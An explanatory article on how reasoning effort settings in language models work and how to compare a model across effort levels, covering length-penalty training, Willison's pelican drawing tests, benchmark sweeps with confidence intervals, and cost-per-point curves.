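# Comparing a language model across reasoning effort levels

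## What an effort setting does and what a comparison across settings asks

Reasoning effort is a setting on a large language model that controls, roughly, how much work the model puts into a response. Most leading models now offer it. The user picks a named level, such as low, medium, high or max, and the underlying model stays the same. At a higher level, the model usually writes more before reaching its answer, so the answer takes longer and costs more. Whether the answer is also better depends on the task. The obvious way to find out is to send the same prompts at several levels and compare the answers, but this is complicated by the fact that two runs of the same model differ even at the same level.

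### Tokens, sampling and reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To write, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation. One unlikely draw near the start of a proof can change everything after it. The same prompt, sent twice at the same settings, therefore tends to produce two different responses. These differences are called sampling noise, and on a hard problem they can mean that one response is right and the other wrong.

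*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) removed most of the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Ordinary users rarely do this, though, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models across their effort levels with default sampling settings.

A reasoning model writes out its working before its answer, and the tokens in that working are called reasoning tokens. Providers often hide them or show only a summary, but still charge for them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives the usage record of a sample response with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. That leaves 162 tokens for the user to read. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, the output costs about 1.2 cents, including about 1.0 cent for the hidden reasoning.

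Sending one request at two levels means changing one word. Here is a shortened version of an example from the same guide, written for an older model, GPT-5.5:

```
{"model": "gpt-5.5", "reasoning": {"effort": "low"},
 "input": "Write a bash script that transposes a matrix."}

{"model": "gpt-5.5", "reasoning": {"effort": "high"},
 "input": "Write a bash script that transposes a matrix."}
```

Each request starts a run, which is one complete attempt at one task under one setting. The user gets two scripts to test and two usage records to compare.

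### From token budgets to named levels

The first reasoning models had no such control. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the machine-learning author Raschka recounts that DeepSeek-R1 produced long reasoning even for simple prompts and had no built-in way to switch it off. Qwen3, a later family of open models, added an on-off switch and a thinking budget, which caps reasoning at a stated number of tokens.

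A thinking budget keeps the bill predictable, but the user has to guess how hard the problem is. A cap of 2,000 tokens is more than a sum needs but too small for a long proof. With named levels, the user instead states a general preference, and the model's training determines what that means for a given problem. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for its Claude models, lists five levels from low to max and recommends effort as the way to control depth of reasoning on models that adjust how much they reason. Kimi's *Reasoning Effort* tells developers who move to Kimi K3 to delete the older thinking configuration and choose low, high or max.

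Other makers use a number instead of names. Thinking Machines' open model, Inkling, takes any value from 0.0 up to but not including 1.0. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes a value from 1 to 100, set by a line of text in the prompt. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces that line with the value 75 and a note that higher values mean more thorough reasoning. The names and defaults are not equivalent from one maker to another.

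### How makers produce the levels

A line of text like that has little reliable effect on a model that wasn't trained with it. Most methods for giving it an effect use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, each attempt receives a reward, and the model is adjusted to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, a longer attempt isn't penalized for its length. Developers create effort levels by adding a penalty for length and varying its size with the level.

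Inkling's training is a plain case. Thinking Machines changed the effort value in the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the user's prompt, and adjusted the cost per token to match. Over many attempts the model learned to write less where tokens were expensive. The company has not published the reward formula, according to Raschka, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives one for a scheme of the same type. An attempt with $\ell$ reasoning tokens at effort level $b$ loses

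$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}$$

from its reward, where $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, $C_{\max}$ caps the deduction, and the coefficient $k(b)$ is larger at lower effort.

For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1, the reference length is 10,000 tokens, and $k$ is 0.5 at a low level and 0.05 at a high one. As long as the deduction stays under the cap, using 4,000 more tokens lowers the reward by $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$ at the low level and $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$ at the high level. If those tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.10, training favours stopping at the low level and continuing at the high one.

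DeepSeek's report goes a step further and assumes that the benefit of each additional token decays roughly exponentially. Write that benefit as $A e^{-\ell/\lambda}$, where $A$ is the benefit of the first token and $\lambda$ sets how fast the benefit fades. The best stopping point is where the benefit of one more token equals its price, $k(b)/L_{\text{norm}}$, which gives

$$\ell^*(b) = \lambda \ln\frac{A\,L_{\text{norm}}}{k(b)}, \qquad \ell^*(b_2)-\ell^*(b_1) = \lambda \ln\frac{k(b_1)}{k(b_2)}.$$

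With $\lambda$ at 3,000 tokens and the tenfold difference in $k$ from the example, the higher level should run about $3{,}000 \times 2.30 \approx 6{,}900$ tokens longer. This holds only if some reasoning is worthwhile at both levels. If a problem is so easy that even the first tokens of reasoning aren't worthwhile at either level, the predicted length is zero at both, and the setting changes nothing. The prediction is approximate in any case. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* warns that the effort instruction can change the model's strategy directly, that generation is random, and that runs with tools vary in their number of turns.

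DeepSeek built the effort modes of its previous generation differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes, Non-think, Think High and Think Max. The company trained separate specialist models for these modes, each with its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once). It then combined the specialists into one model by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of its teachers. Think Max also uses an instruction at the top of the system prompt, beginning "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Raschka interprets this instruction as selecting behaviour that training had already created, and thinks that pasting it into another model would not have the same effect.

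Kimi K3 was also distilled from specialists, but they were trained with a harsher penalty. In Raschka's account of its technical report, the developers estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple problems with checkable answers, a correct response scored 1, an incorrect one 0, and any response over the budget −1, so a wrong answer within the budget scored better than a right answer over it. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right if it answers now. If it continues, it has a 30% chance of going over the budget, and a 90% chance of being right if it stays within it. Answering now scores 0.6 on average and continuing scores $0.7 \times 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.33$, so training pushes the model towards answering now. The developers first trained a max-effort specialist with a generous budget, then tightened the budget for the high- and low-effort specialists. They did this for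 general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and distilled the nine specialists into a single model. When that model is used, a sentence in the prompt, rather than a token budget, sets the effort level.

Less is public about gpt-oss, the open models that OpenAI released in 2025. Users set the models' reasoning effort by putting the keyword low, medium or high in the system prompt. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the models to follow the keyword. Raschka suspects that it both varied the length penalty with the keyword during reinforcement learning and trained the models on example responses of the desired length for each keyword.

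Qwen3's thinking budget limits the number of reasoning tokens and doesn't require effort levels. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts an instruction to finish, and the model answers from whatever partial reasoning it has. According to Raschka, the Qwen3 report says that the developers never explicitly trained this ability, which emerged after they trained the model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. NVIDIA did train Nemotron 3 Ultra for it, by cutting reasoning off at random points and keeping the original answers as targets. Nemotron also lets a user combine a learned effort level, which influences how the model reasons throughout, with a budget, which has no effect until it cuts the reasoning off.

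### A signal and not a budget

Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction for Claude, describing effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." At a low level, Claude models still reason on sufficiently difficult problems, but less than they would on the same problem at a higher level. A separate parameter, the output limit, sets a strict cap on reasoning and answer together. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* similarly says that a value of 0.0 steers Inkling towards no reasoning without forbidding it, and that larger values do not guarantee a longer or more accurate response on any single sample.

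Researchers who have measured what the effort setting does disagree about how to describe it. Hu and Wang gave two gpt-oss models six sets of reasoning problems at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the mean number of reasoning tokens was about the same at high as at low. The difference was larger, but still modest, on tasks with longer reasoning. They concluded that effort sets an upper limit on how much a model generates. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had solved at every level and found that computation generally kept increasing with effort. They concluded that effort behaves "more like a fixed multiplier on computation".

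Differences in models and tasks account for much of this. Short sums need little reasoning, so a higher setting has little to increase, whereas the large increases that Sun and colleagues report come from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a terminal. The measurement also doesn't establish that the setting acts as a ceiling, because even without a ceiling, a model that had learned to weigh tokens against their benefit would use the same number of tokens on easy sums at every level. Distinguishing the two would require hard problems, where a ceiling should leave many responses just under some maximum length, while a learned signal should shift the whole distribution of lengths.

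Hu and Wang's check is worth doing before any comparison of quality. It divides the mean token count at the higher effort level by the mean at the lower level, on the tasks being compared. If the ratio is close to 1 and the runs are alike in other respects, the change in setting hardly affected what the model did, and equal scores don't show whether more effort helps.

According to Anthropic, effort applies to every token in the response, including the answer and tool calls as well as the reasoning, and lower effort leads to fewer and terser tool calls. Anthropic also notes that effort barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2 and does not reliably shorten them on Claude Opus 5. Someone who compares levels by looking only at the answers could easily conclude that the setting is broken.

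With agents, the change in tool use can outweigh the change in reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that, on software-engineering tasks GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, its average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls as effort rose. Each call processes the accumulated history again, so the input cost also rose, from $0.17 to $0.60 per task. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, because it took many more steps to reach the same result, averaging 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

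### The quantities in a comparison

Two numbers describe how a model does on a given task $i$ at a given effort level $e$. The success probability $p(i,e)$ is the share of runs that would succeed if someone ran the task very many times at that level. The mean cost $c(i,e)$ is the average cost of those runs, in dollars, tokens or seconds, and it includes input and tool calls as well as reasoning. The effect of moving from a lower level $e_1$ to a higher level $e_2$ is the difference in each:

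$$\Delta p(i) = p(i,e_2) - p(i,e_1), \qquad \Delta c(i) = c(i,e_2) - c(i,e_1).$$

Suppose a task has a success probability of 0.6 at low effort and 0.8 at high effort, and a run costs 2 cents at low and 7 cents at high. Then $\Delta p = 0.2$ and $\Delta c = 5$ cents, so each additional success costs $5 / 0.2 = 25$ cents, and whether that is worth paying depends on the value of a success.

Repeated runs give only an estimate of $p(i,e)$. Seven successes in ten runs give an estimate of 0.7, but another ten runs might well give 0.5 or 0.9. The probability also depends on the rest of the setup, such as the output limit and the harness (the program that sends the tasks, runs the tools and scores the results), so it can change even when the effort setting stays the same.

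### Three questions that sound alike

People who ask whether high effort is better than low may be asking about this run, the average over runs of this prompt, or the average over tasks of this kind. Evidence that settles one of these questions can be nearly useless for answering another.

Someone who needs one working script can send the prompt at two effort levels, test both scripts and keep the one that works. This settles the question for those two scripts without any statistics, but the result may not hold for the next attempt. Suppose a task has a success probability of 0.6 at low effort and 0.8 at high effort, and is run once at each level. Only the high run succeeds with probability $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. Both succeed with probability 0.48 and both fail with probability 0.08, so the levels look equal in 56% of such trials. In the remaining 12% ($0.6 \times 0.2$), only the low run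 succeeds, and an observer who knew nothing else would wrongly conclude that low effort works better.

$\Delta p(i)$ describes what changes on average for this prompt between effort levels. It matters to anyone who will send the same prompt many times, such as a company that has a model check one configuration file every night. It can only be estimated by running that prompt repeatedly at each level, and running a thousand other prompts would not help much.

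The effect of higher effort on a kind of task is the average of $\Delta p(i)$ over all tasks of that kind, and estimating it requires a sample of tasks. A single run of each of several hundred tasks can estimate the average reasonably well, though it reveals almost nothing about any one task. The average can also hide opposite effects. If higher effort raises the success probability by 0.1 on eight tasks out of ten and lowers it by 0.2 on the other two, the average effect is $(8 \times 0.1 - 2 \times 0.2)/10 = 0.04$, so higher effort is slightly better overall even though it is clearly worse on the other two.

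Sun and colleagues are careful to separate these questions. They ran each mathematics problem ten times and each science question four times at every level, but could run each agent task only once per level. When an agent solved a task at a lower level and failed it at a higher one, they reported an observed reversal without claiming that the task's success probability had fallen. They also argue that the average does not settle the matter for a buyer, because higher effort helps in expectation, "but no user receives the expectation." Each user gets one run, which is a good reason not to trust high effort blindly. But this doesn't help anyone choose a level before the run, when probabilities are all they have to go on.

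The usual ways of comparing levels only partly answer these questions. Showing one run per level side by side assumes that the reader cares about those particular outputs or that they are typical of each level. Reporting a benchmark score and cost for each level assumes that the benchmark resembles the reader's work and that the reader needs an average over its tasks. Comparing levels task by task assumes that both levels faced the same tasks under the same conditions. Any claim about a single task also requires enough runs of that task to distinguish a change in its success probability from luck.

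## The case for one run at each level, shown side by side

The simplest way to compare effort levels is to send one prompt once at each level and put the answers side by side. Many people already compare different models this way. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about vibe-testing, which means judging a model by trying one's own prompts on it. Of these volunteers, 82% had done it, and the most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing outputs side by side. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all had technical backgrounds, so the figure may be much lower among ordinary users.

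The survey suggests why benchmarks have not displaced the habit. In it, 86% of respondents had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores would suggest. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure, respondents most often chose fit with their workflow and style, which anyone can judge directly by looking at the outputs. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking that model to "draw an svg of a circle" at its default level, xhigh. After several minutes, it produced a beautiful animated circle that was nothing like what he wanted, though an automatic check for a circle would probably have passed it.

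The test is also quick and cheap. OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models, Luna, Terra and Sol, generally available on July 9, 2026, and Willison (2026) published drawings by all three at their various effort levels the same day in *The new GPT-5.6 family*. He needed only a prompt, not a set of tasks or a scoring program. The cheapest drawing cost 0.71 cents and the most expensive cost 48.55 cents.

### The pelican test

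That prompt is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle." SVG is a text format that lists shapes with their positions and colours for a browser to draw, so a model that only writes text can still produce a picture. Willison picked the subject because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and pelicans can't ride bicycles. He also thought no AI lab would train a model for something so ridiculous.

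Willison (2026), in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, recalls that the pelican test began as a joke about how difficult models are to compare. To his surprise, better models did tend to draw better pelicans for the first year, but by July 2026 that connection had mostly gone. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was drawing better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, though Willison didn't believe it was comparable to Fable overall. The test also involves no tools, and he thought reliable tool use over long conversations mattered most in new models. He concluded that people shouldn't use pelicans to compare models.

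Some people also suspect that labs train for the test. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) had seven models draw each of eight animals on each of six vehicles three times, for 1,008 drawings in total, and had another model score them. Castillo found no clear sign that any lab had trained specifically on pelicans riding bicycles, but the margins of error were wide, about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The experiment also couldn't detect training on SVG drawing in general, which Google does openly.

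These objections are much weaker when the comparison stays within one model. If Google's work on SVG improves Gemini's pelicans, it presumably improves them at both low and high effort, and the tester only wants to know what changed between the two. In July, Willison was getting "quite a bit of value" from running the prompt at different effort levels, and by September he counted those comparisons among the most interesting things the test still offered. But the test still doesn't involve tools, so it can't show how effort changes an agent's tool calls, where much of the effect occurs.

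### Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The same day, Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, reported one run at each of its five levels:

| Level | Output tokens | Time | Cost | Visible reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| low | 1,998 | 23.8 s | 10.0 cents | none |
| medium | 1,977 | 23 s | 9.9 cents | none |
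| high | 2,612 | 29.6 s | 13.1 cents | a short summary |
| xhigh | 36,767 | 7 min 51 s | $1.83 | lengthy |
| max | 65,927 | 13 min 54 s | $3.30 | lengthy |

The five drawings took about 23 minutes and cost $5.46, of which the two highest levels accounted for $5.13. A tester who stopped at the "high" level would have spent 33 cents and concluded that the setting hardly mattered.

Output tokens account for almost all of the cost. Willison (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, so the 1,998 tokens at low effort cost 9.99 cents, and the prompt adds about 0.03 cents. Time was also roughly proportional to the number of output tokens, since the model wrote about 84 tokens a second at low effort ($1{,}998/23.8$) and 79 at max ($65{,}927/834$).

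The reasoning entries at low and medium were empty. Before running the prompts, Willison had fixed a fault in his software, which wasn't recording reasoning traces correctly. Without the fix, an empty entry could have meant either that the model hadn't reasoned or that the software had lost the record. After the fix, the software captured a summary at high, which makes the blanks at the two lower levels more believable. Willison still wrote only that the model "appeared to skip reasoning entirely". A tester can also check by subtracting the tokens in the visible answer from Claude's output count, which includes reasoning tokens. If almost nothing remains, there was almost no reasoning.

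Willison saw little difference between the low, medium and high drawings. He thought the max drawing was the best pelican he had gotten from any Anthropic model. Its legs were on either side of the frame, its feet were on the pedals, a wing was on the handlebars, and there was a fish in the basket. The reasoning summary at max connects some of the extra tokens to the picture, which makes it better evidence of useful work than the token count alone. In one passage, the model works out that the beak would overlap a helmet and shrinks the helmet so that the beak can attach cleanly.

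Willison then used high effort to make an animated version of the max drawing, because he didn't want to spend another $3. This took 26,201 output tokens and cost $1.37. The original drawing at high effort had used a tenth as many tokens and cost 13 cents, so that price applies only to that prompt. On a different task, the jump between high and xhigh might also appear between other levels, or not at all.

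### Laying out the grid

The comparison needs one row per effort level and one column per model. The token counts, cost, time and a link to the full transcript go under each output. The grid below reproduces Willison's comparison of Google's Gemini 4 models, with a few words in place of each picture. Willison first published the lower three rows and later added the top one (Willison, 2026).

| Level | Carbon | Neon | Hydrogen |
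|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | Unsupported | Detailed beach road, fish in basket; 26,546 tokens, 39.83 cents, 3m 47s | Detailed beach, fish in basket; 31,477 tokens, 23.61 cents, 2m 36s |
| high | Sailor hat, fish in basket, sea; 20,305 tokens, 20.31 cents, 4m 11s | Simpler bicycle, road and sea; 9,691 tokens, 14.55 cents, 1m 11s | Plain bird, flat ground; 5,311 tokens, 3.99 cents, 19s |
| medium | Cap, scarf, basket, beach; 11,020 tokens, 11.03 cents, 1m 53s | Fish in basket, green hills; 7,846 tokens, 11.78 cents, 54s | Simple bird, flat ground; 3,964 tokens, 2.98 cents, 17s |
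| low | Cap, scarf, basket, railing; 9,153 tokens, 9.16 cents, 1m 34s | No basket, road with grass; 4,974 tokens, 7.47 cents, 43s | Thin bicycle, single green line; 2,996 tokens, 2.25 cents, 10s |

The top row was missing at first because Willison hadn't noticed that Neon and Hydrogen supported a fourth level. Without it, Hydrogen looked clearly worse than the others, and he called the difference stark given how close the prices were. At xhigh, Hydrogen used 5.9 times as many tokens as at high ($31{,}477/5{,}311$) and drew a pelican that he considered competitive with Neon's. Checking the maker's documentation for the full list of levels before judging a model can prevent this mistake. If a model lacks a level, writing "Unsupported" in that cell shows readers that the result wasn't omitted.

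The cost figures also let readers compare different models at different effort levels. Hydrogen at xhigh cost 23.61 cents, more than Neon at high, so a buyer who wants a better picture could either raise the effort or change the model. But prices change. Carbon's drawing at high cost 20.31 cents during an introductory discount that Google had scheduled to end on November 30, 2026. At the full price of $20 per million output tokens, the same 20,305 tokens would cost 40.6 cents. If the grid includes token counts, readers can recalculate the costs at current prices.

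The caption should also give the number of input tokens, even though the prompt is the same in every cell. The pelican prompt came to 95 input tokens on Kimi K3, compared with about 10 on OpenAI's models. Willison then sent Kimi K3 just the word "hi", which came to 86 tokens, and suspected a hidden system prompt of about 85 tokens. A hidden prompt could influence the answers, and readers couldn't detect it from the drawing.

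The link to the transcript lets a reader check the picture against what the model wrote. In August 2026 Willison blamed Gemini 3.7 Flash for an invalid SVG, then found that the fault was in his own rendering tool and published a correction. The transcript also includes the model's reasoning when the provider makes it available, but repeating a run exactly requires a fuller record.

Failed runs belong in the grid as well. Claude Fable 5.2 at max used 128,000 tokens on reasoning and ran out before producing an image. At $40 per million output tokens, that run cost $5.12. Sonnet 5.5 did the same at max, at a cost of $1.28. If the tester retries until a picture appears, the grid will make max look more dependable than it was. Castillo did regenerate failed drawings, but recorded how many attempts each one took.

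The choice of prompt probably matters more than any of this. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote short programming problems to suit four imaginary users and had language models judge which of two answers each user would prefer. When the imaginary user was a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. After neutral rewording, it won 6%. They warn that the evidence on whether people agree with these judges on the rewritten prompts was inconclusive. They also compared models rather than effort levels, but a shift that large is still a good reason to fill the grid with a prompt from one's own work. The pelican prompt makes sense mainly for people who want to compare their results with Willison's.

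### What a single run can support

Fable 5.1's output grew about eighteenfold between low and xhigh ($36{,}767/1{,}998 \approx 18.4$), and fourteenfold between high and xhigh alone. Two runs at the same setting can differ a good deal in length, but a gap this large on a short drawing task would be very surprising if the model had handled both requests alike. The xhigh run also contained long reasoning that the low run lacked. A single run per level is therefore strong evidence that the model handled xhigh differently, but much weaker evidence of how big the difference usually is. Another xhigh run might use 20,000 tokens or 60,000, so the eighteenfold figure isn't reliable enough for budgeting. The increase from xhigh to max, a factor of 1.8, could easily be different in another pair of runs.

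The 21-token difference between low and medium is too small to be evidence of anything, since it is about 1% of the output, roughly the code for one small circle. The result for Mistral Large 4 is harder to interpret. The model has two levels, none and high, and in Willison's runs it used 3,275 output tokens at none and 2,717 at high. A 17% reduction from turning reasoning on would be useful, but a few extra feathers in one drawing could account for the difference.

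A pattern that recurs across many cells is more convincing than a result in any one of them. In the Gemini 4 grid, token use rises at every step up in effort, with two steps for Carbon and three each for Neon and Hydrogen. Any one of those eight increases might be luck, but luck is a poor explanation for all of them. In an earlier grid of six OpenAI models, Willison could see at a glance, from whole columns of drawings, that the GPT-5.6 family tended towards bold, bright colours and the GPT-6 family towards muted ones.

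An arithmetic test that Willison ran on Qwen 3.8 27B shows the difference between the two kinds of claim. The model had to add two numbers of up to 13 digits each and answer in words. With reasoning off, he gave it 30 sums for every combination of lengths, and it got 23.57% of the 5,070 sums right. Reasoning made each sum much slower, so at medium effort he ran only one per combination, and the model got 167 out of 169 right. Those runs are enough to show that overall accuracy improved, but not which combinations are harder. One of the two mistakes was on a two-digit number plus an eight-digit one, while the model added two 13-digit numbers correctly. Willison was "confident a second run would produce different results".

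A single run is most likely to mislead about quality. Fable 5.1's pelican at max is one of many it might draw at that level, and so is its plainer pelican at high. The two ranges may overlap heavily. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026), the best GPT-5.6 Sol pelican is from xhigh, not max. Max may really be worse for this prompt, or Sol may have had a good run at xhigh, and the grid can't show which. DeepSeek V4 Pro drew a straw hat and a teal bicycle at low, a long red tongue streaming towards a yellow sun at medium, and musical notes at high. Willison had not noticed such differences between levels in any other model. To attribute them to effort, he would need to know how much three pelicans at the same level differ.

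Repeated runs sometimes differ very little. Willison ran the prompt twice on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got a top hat both times. But a difference that seems visible in one batch can also weaken with more data. When Castillo looked through his drawings, he thought the pelican on a bicycle in GLM-5.2's first batch might be slightly better than its neighbours. When he analysed all three batches together, the advantage was 0.35 points, which was within the range of chance.

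The prompt may also be too hard for the model, in which case readers can't learn much from the drawings at any level. Willison (2026) had 21 compressed versions of a small IBM model, with files from 1.2 to 6.34 gigabytes, draw one pelican each. He found no relation between file size and quality because the drawings were "all pretty terrible". Someone who tried five effort levels on such a model would learn little beyond what each level costs.

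A single run is enough to prove that something can happen. Fable 5.1 can draw a pelican with a leg on each side of the frame, and Fable 5.2 can use up its whole output limit and return nothing. Finding out how often either happens takes repeated runs.

One run can also be enough to make a practical choice when one level takes much longer than another. At xhigh, Qwen 3.8 27B took 21 minutes on Willison's own hardware to draw the best pelican he had seen from a local model. With reasoning off it took 137 seconds, but the feet missed the pedals. Willison wrote that the better drawing was "absolutely not" worth the wait. He didn't need to know how much better xhigh is on average, because no pelican was worth 21 minutes to him. The same model also built him a small web tool for drawing labelled boxes on photographs. The xhigh version worked, while the version made without reasoning put the boxes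 in the wrong place. The slower setting may well have been worth it for that job, although he expected that a few follow-up prompts would have fixed the faster version.

Willison has never claimed much more for the test than this. Willison (2026) calls it "my deeply unscientific benchmark", and in April he said that people who treated it as a robust test of models did so "inadvisably". He also knows which level produced each drawing when he picks a favourite, and a tester who expects max to win may be more inclined to like its drawing. Judging the drawings blind would prevent this. The obvious remedy for the other problems is to run each level again, but the levels that most need it are the expensive ones. A second Fable 5.1 pelican at max would cost $3.30, enough to buy about 33 more at low.

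## The case for a benchmark score and a cost at every level

A tester can run a different prompt instead of running the same one again. An effort sweep does this on a large scale, running the same set of tasks at every effort level and reporting the average score and cost at each level. Good luck on some tasks offsets bad luck on others, so no single run has to be typical.

In the earlier example, with a success probability of 0.6 at low effort and 0.8 at high, a single run at each level had a 68% chance of showing a tie or the wrong order. Suppose instead that 200 tasks have those probabilities. The expected counts are 120 solved at low and 160 at high. The counts have variances of $200 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48$ and $200 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32$, so the gap of 40 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{48+32} \approx 8.9$. Low effort would tie or win only if the gap came out about 4.5 standard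 deviations below its expected value, which would happen less than once in 100,000 sweeps. With only 20 tasks, low effort would tie or win about once in ten sweeps.

A sweep also suits most buyers, who have to choose an effort level for a stream of future work. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day will have a success rate and a bill very close to the average for the level it chooses.

Anthropic advises developers to rerun their own tests across effort levels for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rather than reuse their previous setting. Levels with the same name aren't equivalent across models. For example, a given level produces a different amount of reasoning on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. The default level also changed, from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that high provides most of the gain in capability and that gains above it are uneven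 and depend on the task, so a developer can't tell from this guidance whether xhigh is worth paying for on a particular job.

### Eight models on four benchmarks

Sun and colleagues compared effort levels for GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and four open models (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). Two of their four benchmarks require one response per attempt. Each model attempted the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME 2026 ten times per level and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond four times. The other two benchmarks test agents, with one run per task at each level. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and the team picked 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, four from each of its 11 software repositories.

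For each model and benchmark, the study changed the effort level and kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same. The final benchmark runs cost about $7,500, and the whole study cost about $14,000. Even so, it left out max effort for the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5 because those runs were too expensive.

These are some of the scores, as percentages with 95% intervals. The SWE-Bench Pro row comes from a corrected version of the benchmark, without the repository history that had exposed some of the answers.

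| Model and benchmark | low | medium | high | xhigh |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AIME | 75.7 [65, 85] | 85.3 [75, 94] | 94.7 [89, 99] | 96.7 [93, 99] |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME | 96.7 [90, 100] | 97.7 [95, 100] | 99.7 [99, 100] | 99.7 [99, 100] |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA | 91.0 [87, 94] | 90.7 [87, 94] | 92.3 [89, 95] | 93.1 [90, 96] |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 49.4 [39, 60] | 52.8 [43, 63] | 62.9 [53, 72] | 70.8 [61, 79] |
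| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 76.4 [67, 84] | 76.4 [67, 84] | 85.4 [77, 91] | 82.0 [73, 89] |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Bench Pro | 59.1 [44, 72] | 56.8 [42, 70] | 61.4 [47, 74] | 59.1 [44, 72] |

Luna's improvement on AIME is very clear. It gave 227 correct answers in 300 attempts at low and 290 at xhigh, and the two intervals are far apart. If the 300 attempts were at 300 separate problems, the usual formula would give a narrower interval at low, $1.96\sqrt{0.757 \times 0.243/300} \approx 0.049$, or about 5 points either side of the score. The published interval is about 10 points either side because Sun and colleagues grouped each problem's ten attempts when they calculated it. Repeated attempts at one problem provide little information about how Luna would do on a different one.

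Sol's AIME row is much less useful. Sol was already right 96.7% of the time at low effort, so more effort could add at most 3.3 points. Extra effort may still help Sol on harder mathematics, but a buyer with harder problems would need a harder test to find out.

On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. The difference is too small to conclude that xhigh is worse, and the intervals overlap almost completely. But a buyer can still decide against xhigh because it costs more and the sweep shows no sign that it solves more tasks. On the same tasks, Luna rose from 44 solved at low to 63 at xhigh, so the same effort level can be worth paying for on one model and not on a related one.

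More oddly, some open models scored lower at higher effort levels. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 fell from 80.9% at high to 73.0% at max, and Inkling scored highest with no reasoning, at 42.7% compared with 37.1% at max. The intervals for these scores overlap too. Sun and colleagues point out that, because every level faced the same tasks, a test that matches results task by task is more sensitive than checking whether intervals overlap.

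### Reading a curve of score against cost

A table like that omits cost. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, plots scores on its Intelligence Index against cost. Its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at max effort, where it scored 53.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an older model, but it is a good example because it has a score and a cost at all five reasoning effort levels. The first three columns below come from Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index. The last column divides the extra cost of each step by the points it adds.

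| Level | Index | Cost per task | Step from the level below | Extra cost per extra point |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| low | 51 | $0.18 | | |
| medium | 56 | $0.29 | 5 points for 11 cents | 2.2 cents |
| high | 57 | $0.43 | 1 point for 14 cents | 14 cents |
| xhigh | 59 | $0.63 | 2 points for 20 cents | 10 cents |
| max | 61 | $0.95 | 2 points for 32 cents | 16 cents |

Dubach calls medium "the obvious bargain" and writes that the curve bends at high. The scores and costs support the first claim well. Going from low to medium adds 5 points for 11 cents, while going from medium to max adds another 5 for 66 cents, six times as much. A one-point error in any score wouldn't change that conclusion.

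The bend at high, however, depends on a one-point difference in score. If high had scored 58 instead of 57, the step up to it would cost 7 cents a point and the step from high to xhigh 20 cents a point. High would then look like the last level that is good value, rather than poor value. If the scores are rounded to the nearest whole number, the gain from medium to high could be anything from almost 0 to almost 2 points, so rounding alone could nearly account for the difference. Scores also vary by more than one point between publications. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Sol at max 59 points and a cost of $1.04, compared with 61 points and $0.95 in Dubach's series.

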